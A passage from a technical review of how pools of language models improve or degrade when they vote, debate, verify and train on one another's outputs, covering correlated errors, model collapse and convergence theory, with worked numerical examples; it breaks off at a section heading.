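When each member is right with probability p = 0.60, the vote is right with probability 0.648. If the members train on many such votes until each alone is right with probability 0.648, and their errors remain independent, the next vote is right with probability 0.716. Another round of training under the same conditions raises this to 0.803. Accuracy rises each round because the members started out slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

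The untrained members could also reach an accuracy of 0.803 by drawing more samples. Voting in groups of three reduces 27 of their original answers to nine, and two more rounds reduce those to three and then one. A single vote among all 27 would do better, at over 0.85. Training avoids repeating this work on every new question.

Each round changes the probability p by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. If half of the questions start at 0.8 and half at 0.4, the average is again 0.60.

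| Probability of a correct answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that start at 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Questions that start at 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.627 | 0.597 | 0.550 |

The average peaks after two rounds and then falls towards 0.5, the share of questions on which the right answer led at the start. This rise and fall resembles the one in the experiments with consensus labels. Meanwhile, the members increasingly agree on both kinds of question, so a researcher who tracked only agreement would think they were steadily improving.

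With more than two possible answers, the right one needn't reach one half, as long as it leads. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that if it leads by a margin Δ among K possible answers, a vote of N independent members is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided that N > K/Δ².

This guarantee means little for small pools. With four answers and a lead of ten percentage points, it requires more than 400 votes. But it does show that as the number of votes grows, the result converges on whichever answer led to begin with. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. As a model makes more attempts, the share of problems it solves at least once keeps growing, but the vote settles within a few dozen attempts.

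The calculation assumed that members learn the vote's probabilities and stay independent. If instead each question yields one fixed training answer and all three members learn it perfectly, their average accuracy on those questions is 0.648. They then always agree, so further votes on the same questions add nothing. Any later gain must come from new questions or from skills that carry over between questions.

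### The generation–verification gap

Voting is only one way for models to check their own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that covers all of them. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f. A checker g, which may be the same model, scores each response y to a question x, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The reweighted model f[w(g)] gives each response a probability proportional to f(y | x) × w(g(x, y)). The generation–verification gap is the improvement that results:

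gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

If 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, and 66% of the answers it approves are right, the gap on that question is 6 percentage points. Training on the approved answers raises the score by at least the gap minus an error term for imperfect imitation. In the voting illustration, the gap was 2.4 points in the first round, 0.3 in the second and −3.0 in the third.

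Song and colleagues measured this gap in base models, which have not been trained as assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 responses to every question and then checked them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap under almost every method of checking. Among larger models, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with the computation used in the original training, provided the method of checking was suitable.

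Models gained almost nothing on factual questions from filtering their own answers. A Qwen2 model with 72 billion weights answered 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. This fits the information argument, because a model checks a remembered date using the same memory that produced it. Filtering also doesn't always help when answers are easy to check. A person can check a completed four-by-four Sudoku grid in seconds, but only the largest models gained from filtering their solutions. The 72-billion-weight model went from 8.8% correct to 25.8%, while smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing.

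When one model checked another, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank with the answering model's. This puts the strongest model in a pool at a disadvantage, because its mistakes are the hardest to catch and only weaker models can check them. Combining different checks widened the gap somewhat. With the 72-billion-parameter model, three ways of asking for a verdict gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

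Song and colleagues also ran the process in rounds on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Over the same rounds, the models became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to approve correct answers it rarely gives, so training removes them.

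Song and colleagues' measurements may also help explain why members outscored their teachers in the single–multi evolution loop. In the first round, two of Song and colleagues' models improved by more than the gap, so they did better than the filtered answers they trained on. Song and colleagues attributed the extra improvement to answer format. Before training, a strict grader didn't count some correct answers because they weren't in the required form, but after one round this no longer happened. On the same benchmark, the loop's members trained on answers from a router that scored 80% and ended at 90%, so format is a more plausible explanation for part of that rise than the loop's own results suggested.

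### Sharpening towards answers the model already favours

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest how such a gap could arise even if a model has no separate skill at checking. Computing the probability of an existing response is quick, but finding the most probable complete response can require an enormous search.

In the gem problem, suppose that m1 starts by trying out values with probability 0.6 and by subtracting 35 from 175 with probability 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The first start leads to three different, equally likely solutions, each with a total probability of 0.2. The second leads nine times out of ten to a single solution that ends in 595, which has a total probability of 0.36. A program that always picks the most likely next step takes the first path and misses the most likely solution. Drawing many solutions and keeping the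 most probable one would find it.

Huang and colleagues call any process *sharpening* if it shifts a model towards responses with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Their theory uses the simplest such score, log π(y | x), the log-probability that the original model π gives to response y. Let y*(x) be the most probable response to question x. A trained model counts as (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of the questions. How hard this is depends on coverage,

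C = the average over questions of 1/π(y*(x) | x).

This term is 2.8 for a favoured solution with probability 0.36 and 1,000 for one with probability 0.001, roughly the number of samples it takes to see that solution once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C. Drawing many responses, keeping the most probable one and training on it comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C, but only for models with a suitable mathematical structure.

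In their experiments, the most probable of 50 responses was right more often than a single random one for every combination of model and task. It was also right more often than the usual method, which picks the most probable word at each step, in many cases but not all. Training preserved some of the benefit in four combinations that had looked promising beforehand. Relative to word-by-word choice, Phi-3.5-mini improved by 19% on MATH, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K, and Mistral 7B improved by 9% on MATH. These figures come from the best version saved during each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. In some cases the most probable response was a short one that skipped the reasoning, and accuracy fell.

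The theory does not guarantee that the response a model favours is correct. Sharpening leads a model to the responses it already favours, as repeated voting does, and Huang and colleagues treat the majority answer as another self-reward. A pool of models can get further only if the responses it favours collectively are better than those each member favours alone. Suppose the correct answer is 595, and m1 gives 560 with probability 45% and 595 with 40%, while m3 gives 420 with 45% and 595 with 40%. Sharpening either model alone would produce a wrong answer. Averaging their predictions keeps 595 at 40% and lowers the two wrong answers to 22.5% each, so 595 becomes the favourite. If both models favoured 420, it would remain the favourite after averaging.

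### Debate as a process without a direction

Members of a debate read one another's reasoning as well as the answers, but Choi and colleagues present a mathematical model in which debate can do no more than a vote. Each member holds a positive number α(k) for every possible answer k and gives that answer with probability α(k) divided by the sum of all its numbers. After each exchange, it adds 1 to α(k) for every member, itself included, that answered k.

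Suppose that five identical members hold 6 for the answer 595 and 4 for 420, so each is right with probability 60%. On average three of them will answer 595 and two 420. The numbers become 9 and 6, which is still 60%. Luck can move the debate, to 11/15 or 73% if all five say 595 and to 6/15 or 40% if none does, but these movements cancel out on average. In general, a member with a total of A that reads n answers, each right with probability p, can expect to hold

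(pA + pn)/(A + n) = p.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value is always its current value. Debate is a martingale in this model, so voting is the only source of gain.

The result requires a member's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of those it reads. This is true if all members are identical and everyone reads everyone. When members differ, Choi and colleagues show the same for the pool's collective belief, provided that everyone reads everyone and the members' totals are equal. It can fail if members read only their neighbours. The most restrictive assumption is that members only count answers. When m1 corrected its number of rubies after reading the other solutions, it may have followed an argument, which the mathematical model does not include.

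For each model, Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies on seven benchmarks, using three formats that lasted two, three or five exchanges.

| Average accuracy, % | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Best debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Worst debate | 65.5 | 56.7 |

On most benchmarks, the members' average accuracy stayed roughly flat during debate, as the theory predicts, but some results were worse. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81% alone and 99% by vote. When every member read every other member's responses in a debate, the score fell to 76% after two exchanges and 67% after three. If debate only shuffled beliefs, the score shouldn't end so far below that of a single model.

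Members also gave correct answers and then abandoned them. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to prevent this, Qwen's average after five exchanges rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Two methods that don't need the key, in which members keep or sometimes adopt the majority's answer, beat ordinary debate but not the plain vote. In the tests with varied members, the members were all copies of Qwen with different roles in their prompts, so the results don't show how different models would debate.

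Later papers mostly accept the theorem and add a mechanism that gives right answers more influence than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) pairs the theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that a single response that strongly fits the true concept raises expected correctness in the next exchange. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), members weight each answer by its author's confidence, which raises expected accuracy if confidence correlates with correctness. More diversity raises only the chance of starting with a right answer, and the debate itself still doesn't change expected accuracy. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) has each member privately critique what it reads, and derives an upward trend in expected accuracy if training has taught members to criticise in favour of the truth.

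In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weigh the answers that debate corrects against those it spoils. Debate raises accuracy when the models adopt a right answer that only a minority held, or find one that none had proposed. It lowers accuracy when they abandon a right majority answer. Suppose the majority vote is right on 70% of questions and a minority holds the right answer on another 15%. If debate corrects 30% of the questions where a minority was right, accuracy rises by 4.5 points. If it also spoils 5% of the right majority answers, accuracy falls by 3.5 points, leaving a net gain of 1 point.

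In this version of the theory, each member adds the evidence for an answer to that answer's vote count. If two members say 420 and one says 595, a reader with no prior preference chooses 595 only if its argument is worth more than one extra vote. Real models vary in whether they can supply such evidence. Under the same procedure, Qwen3-4B showed an upward trend and Qwen2.5-3B did not. Debate among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% on eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote of 20 samples at a similar computing cost. However, 2.5 of those 3.2 points come from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. The average gain on the other seven sets was 0.8 points.

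The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the models in a pool can recognise a sound argument when they read one, which is the generation–verification gap again. The answer determines what is worth training on in a loop. If members can't recognise sound arguments, the vote is the only part of a debate that improves on an average member.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Everything a pool can do beyond its best member depends on its members failing on different questions, or at least in different ways. A common measure is the correlation ρ between two models' errors. If n models have an average correlation of ρ, their average carries about as much information as that of

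n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measure this for models that judge text. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) does so for rough estimates of unknown quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) for forecasts of real events.

| Source | What was compared | Error correlation | Independent equivalent |
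|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models as judges, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Estimates by different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 of 30 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

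The last equivalent follows from the formula. Such correlations are typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The equivalents describe how uncertain an average is and do not directly predict a vote's accuracy.

Correlations of this kind mix random and systematic errors, which affect a loop differently. In the voting illustration with easy and hard questions, members err independently on each question, but their errors correlate at 0.17 across all questions because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. The study of rough estimates separates the two kinds of error. One model's estimates for a question scatter almost independently around their average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Taking more samples removes this scatter but not the error in the average itself, which different models largely share.

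Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, against an expected 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. The three frontier judges in the table, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time and erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model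 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Choosing members from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive how often two models with error rates p1 and p2 both accept the same false claim:

p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

If two models each err 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both are wrong 4.2% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. But if the less similar partner errs 15% of the time, the result is 4.3%, and the lower correlation brings no gain. Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations within and across model families, using small classifiers that extract verdicts from the models' internal activity. Shared errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a different type of classifier they were 8.4% and 8.9%, so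 mixing families made no consistent difference.

Hossain and colleagues found the same tension when they added five small open judges to six frontier ones. The panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different companies were still more accurate by themselves, at 93.3%.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, each has made at least one mistake. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to set a lower limit on the rate of shared error. A pool of models could run this check on itself, but the check misses the most harmful errors, in which every member is wrong without contradicting itself.

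A different limit applies to any method that returns one of the members' answers, such as a vote or a router. Its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). Among 67 models from 21 developers, all failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, so β was 5.2% and the limit was 94.8%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted a β of only about 2%. In a smaller pool of 15 models, perfect routing would have raised accuracy from the best model's 92.3% to 96.7%, but the best of four routers tested achieved only 9% of that gain. This limit doesn't apply to the whole loop, because a debate can produce an answer that no member first proposed and training changes the members. It does show how much the pool could teach before the loop trains it, if it always picked its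 best answer.

Part of the measured overlap in models' errors comes from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 tested models had answered wrongly, and found that the test was flawed in some cases of near-unanimous error. Votes can still be useful when errors overlap. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can pick out correct solutions better than reward models trained to grade reasoning step by step, and identifies the difference between the models' errors as the deciding factor.

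## Theory of convergence and drift over many rounds

Measurements of shared error describe a pool of models at one moment. Each round of training changes the models and may increase the errors they share. Over many rounds, their outputs can settle, the models can become alike (homogenisation), or the pool can permanently lose quality or range (collapse). Theorists first studied these outcomes for one model trained on its own output, and results for several models have appeared since 2025.

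### One model that trains on its own output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe model collapse as a process in which data generated by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less.

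The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample. Suppose a model gives a certain unusual solution 5% of the time, and its successor learns the exact frequencies in ten of its answers. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten contains the unusual solution, and in that case it never comes back. If this goes on long enough, only one answer survives. Shumailov and colleagues show that each answer's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. A model that was right 60% of the time on the gem problem would end up always right with probability 60% and always wrong with probability 40%. Its expected accuracy stays the same, but it loses all its variety. (A real language model uses the same weights for many questions, so a lost answer can regain some probability when the model trains on similar problems.)

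In their second theorem, each generation estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from a fixed number of samples that the previous generation produced. The variance shrinks to zero, and the expected squared distance from the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders at random, while the shrinking variance contributes only a bounded amount. The mean's steps shrink with the variance, so the mean settles in a typical run, but rare runs in which it travels very far dominate the expected squared distance. Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, prove for a closely related case that the expected unsquared distance stays bounded.

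Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement in this literature. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

The standard remedy for collapse is to keep earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. To see why, suppose every batch has the same size. The newest batch then makes up 1/t of the training set at the t-th fit, and its noise adds σ²/t² to the variance. The total approaches σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 1.64σ². With replacement, every fit adds σ², so the variance grows without limit.

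*Collapse or Thrive* confirms that replacing all real data with synthetic data leads to collapse in three settings, including the fine-tuning of language models. Keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it doesn't always prevent collapse, however. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that, under certain assumptions, a common fitting method can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily quickly even though the original data are still in the training set.

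Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers of large models don't delete all their earlier data, so experiments with full replacement exaggerate the danger. This objection is weaker for a pool that trains in rounds, because each round's joint answers usually replace the previous ones. But the members keep their weights, which a short period of training may change only slightly.

Repeated training can also produce a more orderly result. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a theory in which successive learners settle on a structured data set, but the theory covers only simplified networks.

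### Two models that learn from their average

A small illustration with invented numbers shows how a second model changes the problem. Each of two models holds one value, which might stand for an estimate or for a habit such as the typical length of an answer. They start at 0 and 10. In every round, each model's new value is

(1 − α) × its original value + α × the pool's current average.

The average starts at 5. With α = 0.5, the first model moves to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the second to 7.5. Their average is still 5, so they stay at 2.5 and 7.5. With α = 1, both move to 5.

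Suppose each round adds independent noise of variance σ² to the average. Each round also multiplies earlier deviations by α, so a variance of v becomes α²v + σ² in the next round. The variance settles at σ²/(1 − α²) if α is below 1, but grows by σ² every round without limit if α = 1.

| α | First model, without noise | Second model, without noise | Long-run variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
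| 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.3σ² |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 5.05 | 50σ² |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | No limit |

Homogenisation and drift are therefore different. At α = 0.99, the models are almost identical, but their average is still anchored to its starting point. At α = 1, the average is no longer anchored, and the models drift together.

Whether agreement is good or bad depends on what the starting values represented. If both were estimates of the same quantity with independent errors of equal size, their average of 5 is a better estimate than either. If the true value was 10, the second model has moved from the correct value to a wrong one.

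The rule's use of each model's *original* value also matters. If each model instead keeps half of its *current* value and takes the other half from the average, the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 5, 2.5 and so on towards zero. The noise in the average also accumulates without limit, as it does at α = 1. Feng and colleagues' multi-student distillation is closer to this second rule if members write new answers in every round. Training on their own current answers can then slow the loss of diversity, but stopping it would require them to keep training on answers from before the first round.

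### How knowledge passes from one model to another

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) analyses a general version of this process. Several developers each fit a linear model, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The true coefficients θ are the same for all developers. Each developer has private data, and all of them share some public data. In every round, all the models add newly generated data to a common collection. Each developer then refits its model, giving weight α to the generated data and 1 − α to the original real data. A second parameter, β, divides the weight on real data between private and public data.

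With the estimates of all the models stacked in one long list θ(t), the update is

θ(t) = P r + Q θ(t−1) + Q e(t).

Here r contains the estimates that the real data alone would give, and e(t) is the effect of random noise in the generated data. The matrices P and Q determine how much each model's estimates depend on the real data and on the pool's previous estimates.

The long-run result depends on the spectral radius of Q, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, repeated multiplication by Q shrinks any deviation to zero. In the two-model illustration, the spectral radius is α. Vu and colleagues prove that if the radius is below 1 and each refit has a unique solution, every model's expected estimate converges to the true θ and its variance to a finite limit. The radius is below 1 for every α below 1 if each model generates data on the same kinds of input as its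 private data. At α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A model may start out biased because its own data contain no information about some coefficients. After t rounds, its bias is the initial bias multiplied by all the Q matrices so far. The bias vanishes if the product of these matrices goes to zero, and models that start unbiased stay unbiased.

Suppose two models estimate a coefficient whose true value is 10. Only the first has private data about it, and the second starts at 0. There are no public data, α is 0.5, and the models generate equal amounts of data about this coefficient. Without noise, their estimates change as follows.

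| Round | Model with private data | Model without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| In the long run | 10 | 10 |

The second model learns the coefficient without seeing the private data. The first model initially gets worse because it trains partly on outputs from a partner that has not yet learned the coefficient, and it recovers only because it trains on its real data again in every round. At α = 1, both models would stay at 5. The dilution disappears if each model generates data only on what its own real data cover. The second model then reaches 10 after one round, and the first stays at 10 throughout. For a pool of language models, this favours routing questions to the models that are accurate on the subject, provided the router can identify them.

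Vu and colleagues also compare the long-run error with that of an ideal model trained on everyone's real data. In a system of four models, each with data on only part of the problem, small to moderate values of α improved on no exchange, and the improvement was larger when the developers relied more on private data. In this theory, the benefit of exchange comes from real data that some models have and others lack.

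### Pools with and without an anchor

In the theory of Vu and colleagues, every model learns from every other. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, allow any pattern of who learns from whom. They represent this pattern as a graph with an arrow from each teacher to each of its students. A node with no incoming arrow never changes, so they call it a stable source. It can be a supply of natural data or a frozen model trained on such data.

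They compare each model's error with the error it would have after training on an equal amount of natural data. Collapse means that this ratio grows without limit. Their condition has two steps:

- Find every learner that no stable source reaches, either directly or through other models. All of these collapse.
- Then find every model that learns from any of them, directly or indirectly. These collapse as well.

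All other learners keep a bounded error ratio. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, as samples become large, for a wide class of other estimators. The regression proof assumes that each teacher always supplies at least a fixed share of its student's data and that the data per round grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For the models that don't collapse, it also assumes that all models would have errors of similar size if trained on natural data.

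Surprisingly, the second step implies that a model can collapse even if it receives natural data. In one of their examples, three models distil from one another, and a fourth trains on natural data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if natural data make up most of the fourth model's training set. In another example, four models learn from a frozen one, and one of the four also receives natural data. None collapses, but if the frozen model starts to learn from one of its students, all five do.

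A pool whose members train only on one another's answers has no stable source, so by this condition every member collapses. Freezing one original member and letting all the others learn from it would prevent that. However, a bounded ratio only keeps the members' error from growing forever. It doesn't guarantee that they will improve or even match the frozen member.

When one model refits to the same amount of its own data each round, the error ratio after t rounds is t + 1, which grows without limit. But after the three rounds of the single–multi evolution loop, the ratio would be only 4, and four times a small error may still be small. The theorem therefore can't predict what an experiment of that length will find.

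Gao and Li's results seem at first to contradict the claim that a frozen model is enough. They study a text model that chooses from a fixed list of captions and an image model that draws a bell-shaped cloud of points for each caption. After the image model illustrates the chosen captions, the text model infers which captions probably led to those images and adopts the resulting frequencies. Even with a frozen image model, the text model ends up choosing a single caption, unless the images don't depend on the caption.

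In the graph of Wu and colleagues, a frozen model contributes its own samples of the target data, whereas Gao and Li's frozen image model only illustrates captions that the text model chose. It therefore can't restore a caption that the text model has stopped using. By the same reasoning, a frozen member of a pool may stabilise the others if it writes its own answers, but not if it only rephrases theirs.

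Gao and Li prove that outside material prevents complete collapse. They measure the text model's variety by the chance that two random captions differ, which starts at 0.8 for five equally likely captions. Suppose that in each round a new caption appears with probability 5% and takes 1% of the total probability, and that the model trains on 1,000 samples. Their formula then guarantees a long-run average variety of at least 0.019. If each new caption takes 10%, the guarantee rises to 0.18. The actual variety may be higher, but proving that a pool avoids complete collapse doesn't rule out that it loses most of its variety.

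### How fast the members become alike

In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse networks in which the models need not be linear and each has different real data. In every round, model i trains on its own real data plus generated data with relative weight λ. A share w(i, j) of the generated data comes from model j. They assume that the network has a fixed point, a state that another round of training would not change, and ask whether the models return to it after a small disturbance.

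Each model has an amplification factor, which in simplified notation is

g = λm / (h + λ(h − e)).

Here m measures how strongly changes in the teachers affect the student's training, and h measures how sharply the student's real data single out its best settings. The correction e grows with the gap between the teachers' output and the student's real data, and must be smaller than h. With the invented values m = 0.9, h = 1 and e = 0.2, g is 0.5 when λ = 1 and reaches 1 when λ = 10. Disturbances therefore fade more slowly when there is more generated data relative to real data.

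Multiplying g(i) by w(i, j) for every pair gives a matrix D. If the spectral radius of D is below 1, the network returns to the fixed point, and the disturbance shrinks in the long run by at least that factor per round. The spectral radius can be below 1 only if the product of the entries around every closed loop of models is below 1. Two models that learn only from each other with factors of 0.8 and 1.2 meet this requirement, since the product is 0.96. A product above 1 rules out the guarantee, but the network may still be stable, because a spectral radius below 1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

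At the fixed point, learning from one another has reduced the differences between the models. Wei and colleagues measure diversity as the variance of the models' average outputs, after a fixed program has converted the outputs to lists of numbers. For networks in which influence is symmetric, all models have the same λ, and each reproduces its training mixture exactly in that representation, they prove that

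diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data / (1 + λμ₂)².

The algebraic connectivity μ₂ is small if the network falls into weakly connected groups. If two models each take half of their generated text from the other, μ₂ is 1. With equal amounts of real and generated data (λ = 1), at most a quarter of the variance then remains. In the two-model illustration at α = 0.5, exactly a quarter remained, as the variance fell from 25 to 6.25. If each model takes only 10% of its generated text from the other, μ₂ is 0.2, and up to 69% of the variance can remain.

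As λ increases, the bound falls towards zero, so a symmetric, connected pool with very little real data would become almost uniform. Wei and colleagues also give a bound for networks without these restrictions, but as printed it is never lower than twice the diversity of the real data, so it can't be used to show that diversity is lost.

They tested these ideas on image generators, not language models. A larger share of generated images lowered quality in every network, and denser networks generally lost diversity faster. Models that retrained in isolation were an exception because they deteriorated in different ways, which the measure counted as diversity. Measured diversity can therefore rise even when the models in a pool are getting worse.

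The speed of collapse also depends on sample size. In Gao and Li's system, an update on N samples removes on average at most a fraction 1/N of the text model's variety. Their approximation for the image model implies that, with 1,000 samples per round, the spread of images halves in about 110 rounds for a caption with a probability of 6% and in about 630 for one with a probability of 34%. Rare material therefore disappears first. Letting both models learn speeds up the loss, because less varied images make the caption easier to infer, and less varied captions leave the rare ones with fewer images. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that sampling at a low temperature also removes unusual outputs from the generated text before training.

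### What changes when the pool filters its answers

All four theories of interacting models assume that the generated training data is an ordinary random sample of the teachers' outputs. This assumption fails when a pool of language models votes on, ranks or discards answers before training, and the consequences differ by theory.

The analysis by Vu and colleagues requires an update in which every model's samples count equally and errors are noise that averages zero. A vote between the answers 595 and 420 selects one of them rather than a value in between, and if most models share an error, the errors no longer average out. The models in the analysis also use correct real data in every round, which a pool that trains only on its own answers can't do.

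The graph condition of Wu and colleagues can be wrong in both directions. Suppose that m2 is a frozen member that correctly answers 595, while m1 and m3 both answer 420. The graph still has arrows from m2 to the others, but a majority vote keeps m2's answer out of the training text. The assumption that each teacher supplies a fixed share of the data then fails on exactly the questions where m2 is needed as an anchor. Conversely, a program that tests answers could stop errors from accumulating, but it doesn't appear in the graph as a source because it writes no training text.

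Wei and colleagues assume that the shares w(i, j) are constant and that each model has its own real data in every round. Filtering makes the shares depend on what the models have just written, so D no longer describes the feedback. In Gao and Li's text model with a frozen partner, the expected probability of each caption stays the same from one update to the next, and which caption survives is random. A filter biases the process toward the outputs it favours, which is good if those are correct answers and bad if they are popular mistakes.

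Filtering can also reduce variety much faster than sampling noise does. A model that learns the frequencies in 32 unfiltered answers loses on average 1/32 of its variety per pass, so ten passes over the same question would remove about 27%. In contrast, the model that Shafayat and colleagues rewarded for agreement among 32 answers collapsed within a few passes.

The same kind of stability test applies to a vote. In the earlier illustration, a vote of three turns p into 3p² − 2p³. Each round multiplies a small deviation from a resting point by roughly the curve's slope there, 6p(1 − p). The slope is 1.5 at p = 1/2, so an even split is unstable. It is 0 at both p = 0 and p = 1, so a pool that agrees on a wrong answer is just as stable as one that agrees on the right answer.

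An anchor limits both the damage and the gain from such a vote. In the same mix of questions as before, half start at p = 0.8 and half at p = 0.4, but each new p is now half the original value plus half the result of the vote. The easy questions settle at 0.88 and the hard ones at 0.32. Average accuracy rises from 0.600 to 0.612 in the first round, then settles at 0.601. The anchor prevents the long decline that voting alone produced, but it preserves the members' original errors as well as their original knowledge.

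## Measured drift in groups of models trained on each other's text

Several experiments have trained groups of models on one another's text for five to twenty rounds, more than most of the improvement studies ran, but without a real collaboration step. In each round, the models write text, a program mixes it, and the models train on all or part of the mixture, with no step that selects the better answers. The results therefore show how far a group drifts when it trains on unselected text, but not whether a good selection rule would turn that drift into improvement or a bad one would make it worse. The models are also small, with 125 million to 3 billion weights.

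### Three members with different tasks

Vu and colleagues tested their theory on three copies of OPT-350m, an old model from Meta with 350 million weights. Each copy first trained on a private task: science questions from SciQ, school mathematics from GSM8K, or grade-school science from ARC. In each of 15 rounds, each model completed prompts from its own task, and all three then trained on a new mixture of 12,500 texts. As in the theory, α was the share of the mixture that was generated text, and β was the share of the rest that was private text. Books served as the public text. The experiment used values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for both α and β.

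Without generated text (α = 0), members did worse on each other's tasks than on their own. For example, one member had a loss of about 3 on a task, while the member trained on that task had a loss of about 2. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the words in the correct answer. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% per word and a loss of 2 to 14%. Once the mixture included generated text, the first member's loss also fell to about 2. At α = 0.5, the members' losses on each task became nearly the same whatever the value of β. The two science members also helped each other, as long as the real data included some private text.

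This is good evidence that members can learn one another's tasks without seeing the private data. It is weaker evidence that they became alike, because models with equal average losses can still make different errors. As in the theory, the gains came from real data that only some members had. The theory predicts that errors rise when models train only on generated text (α = 1), and Vu and colleagues report that the language models behaved much as predicted.

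### Eight members that drift together

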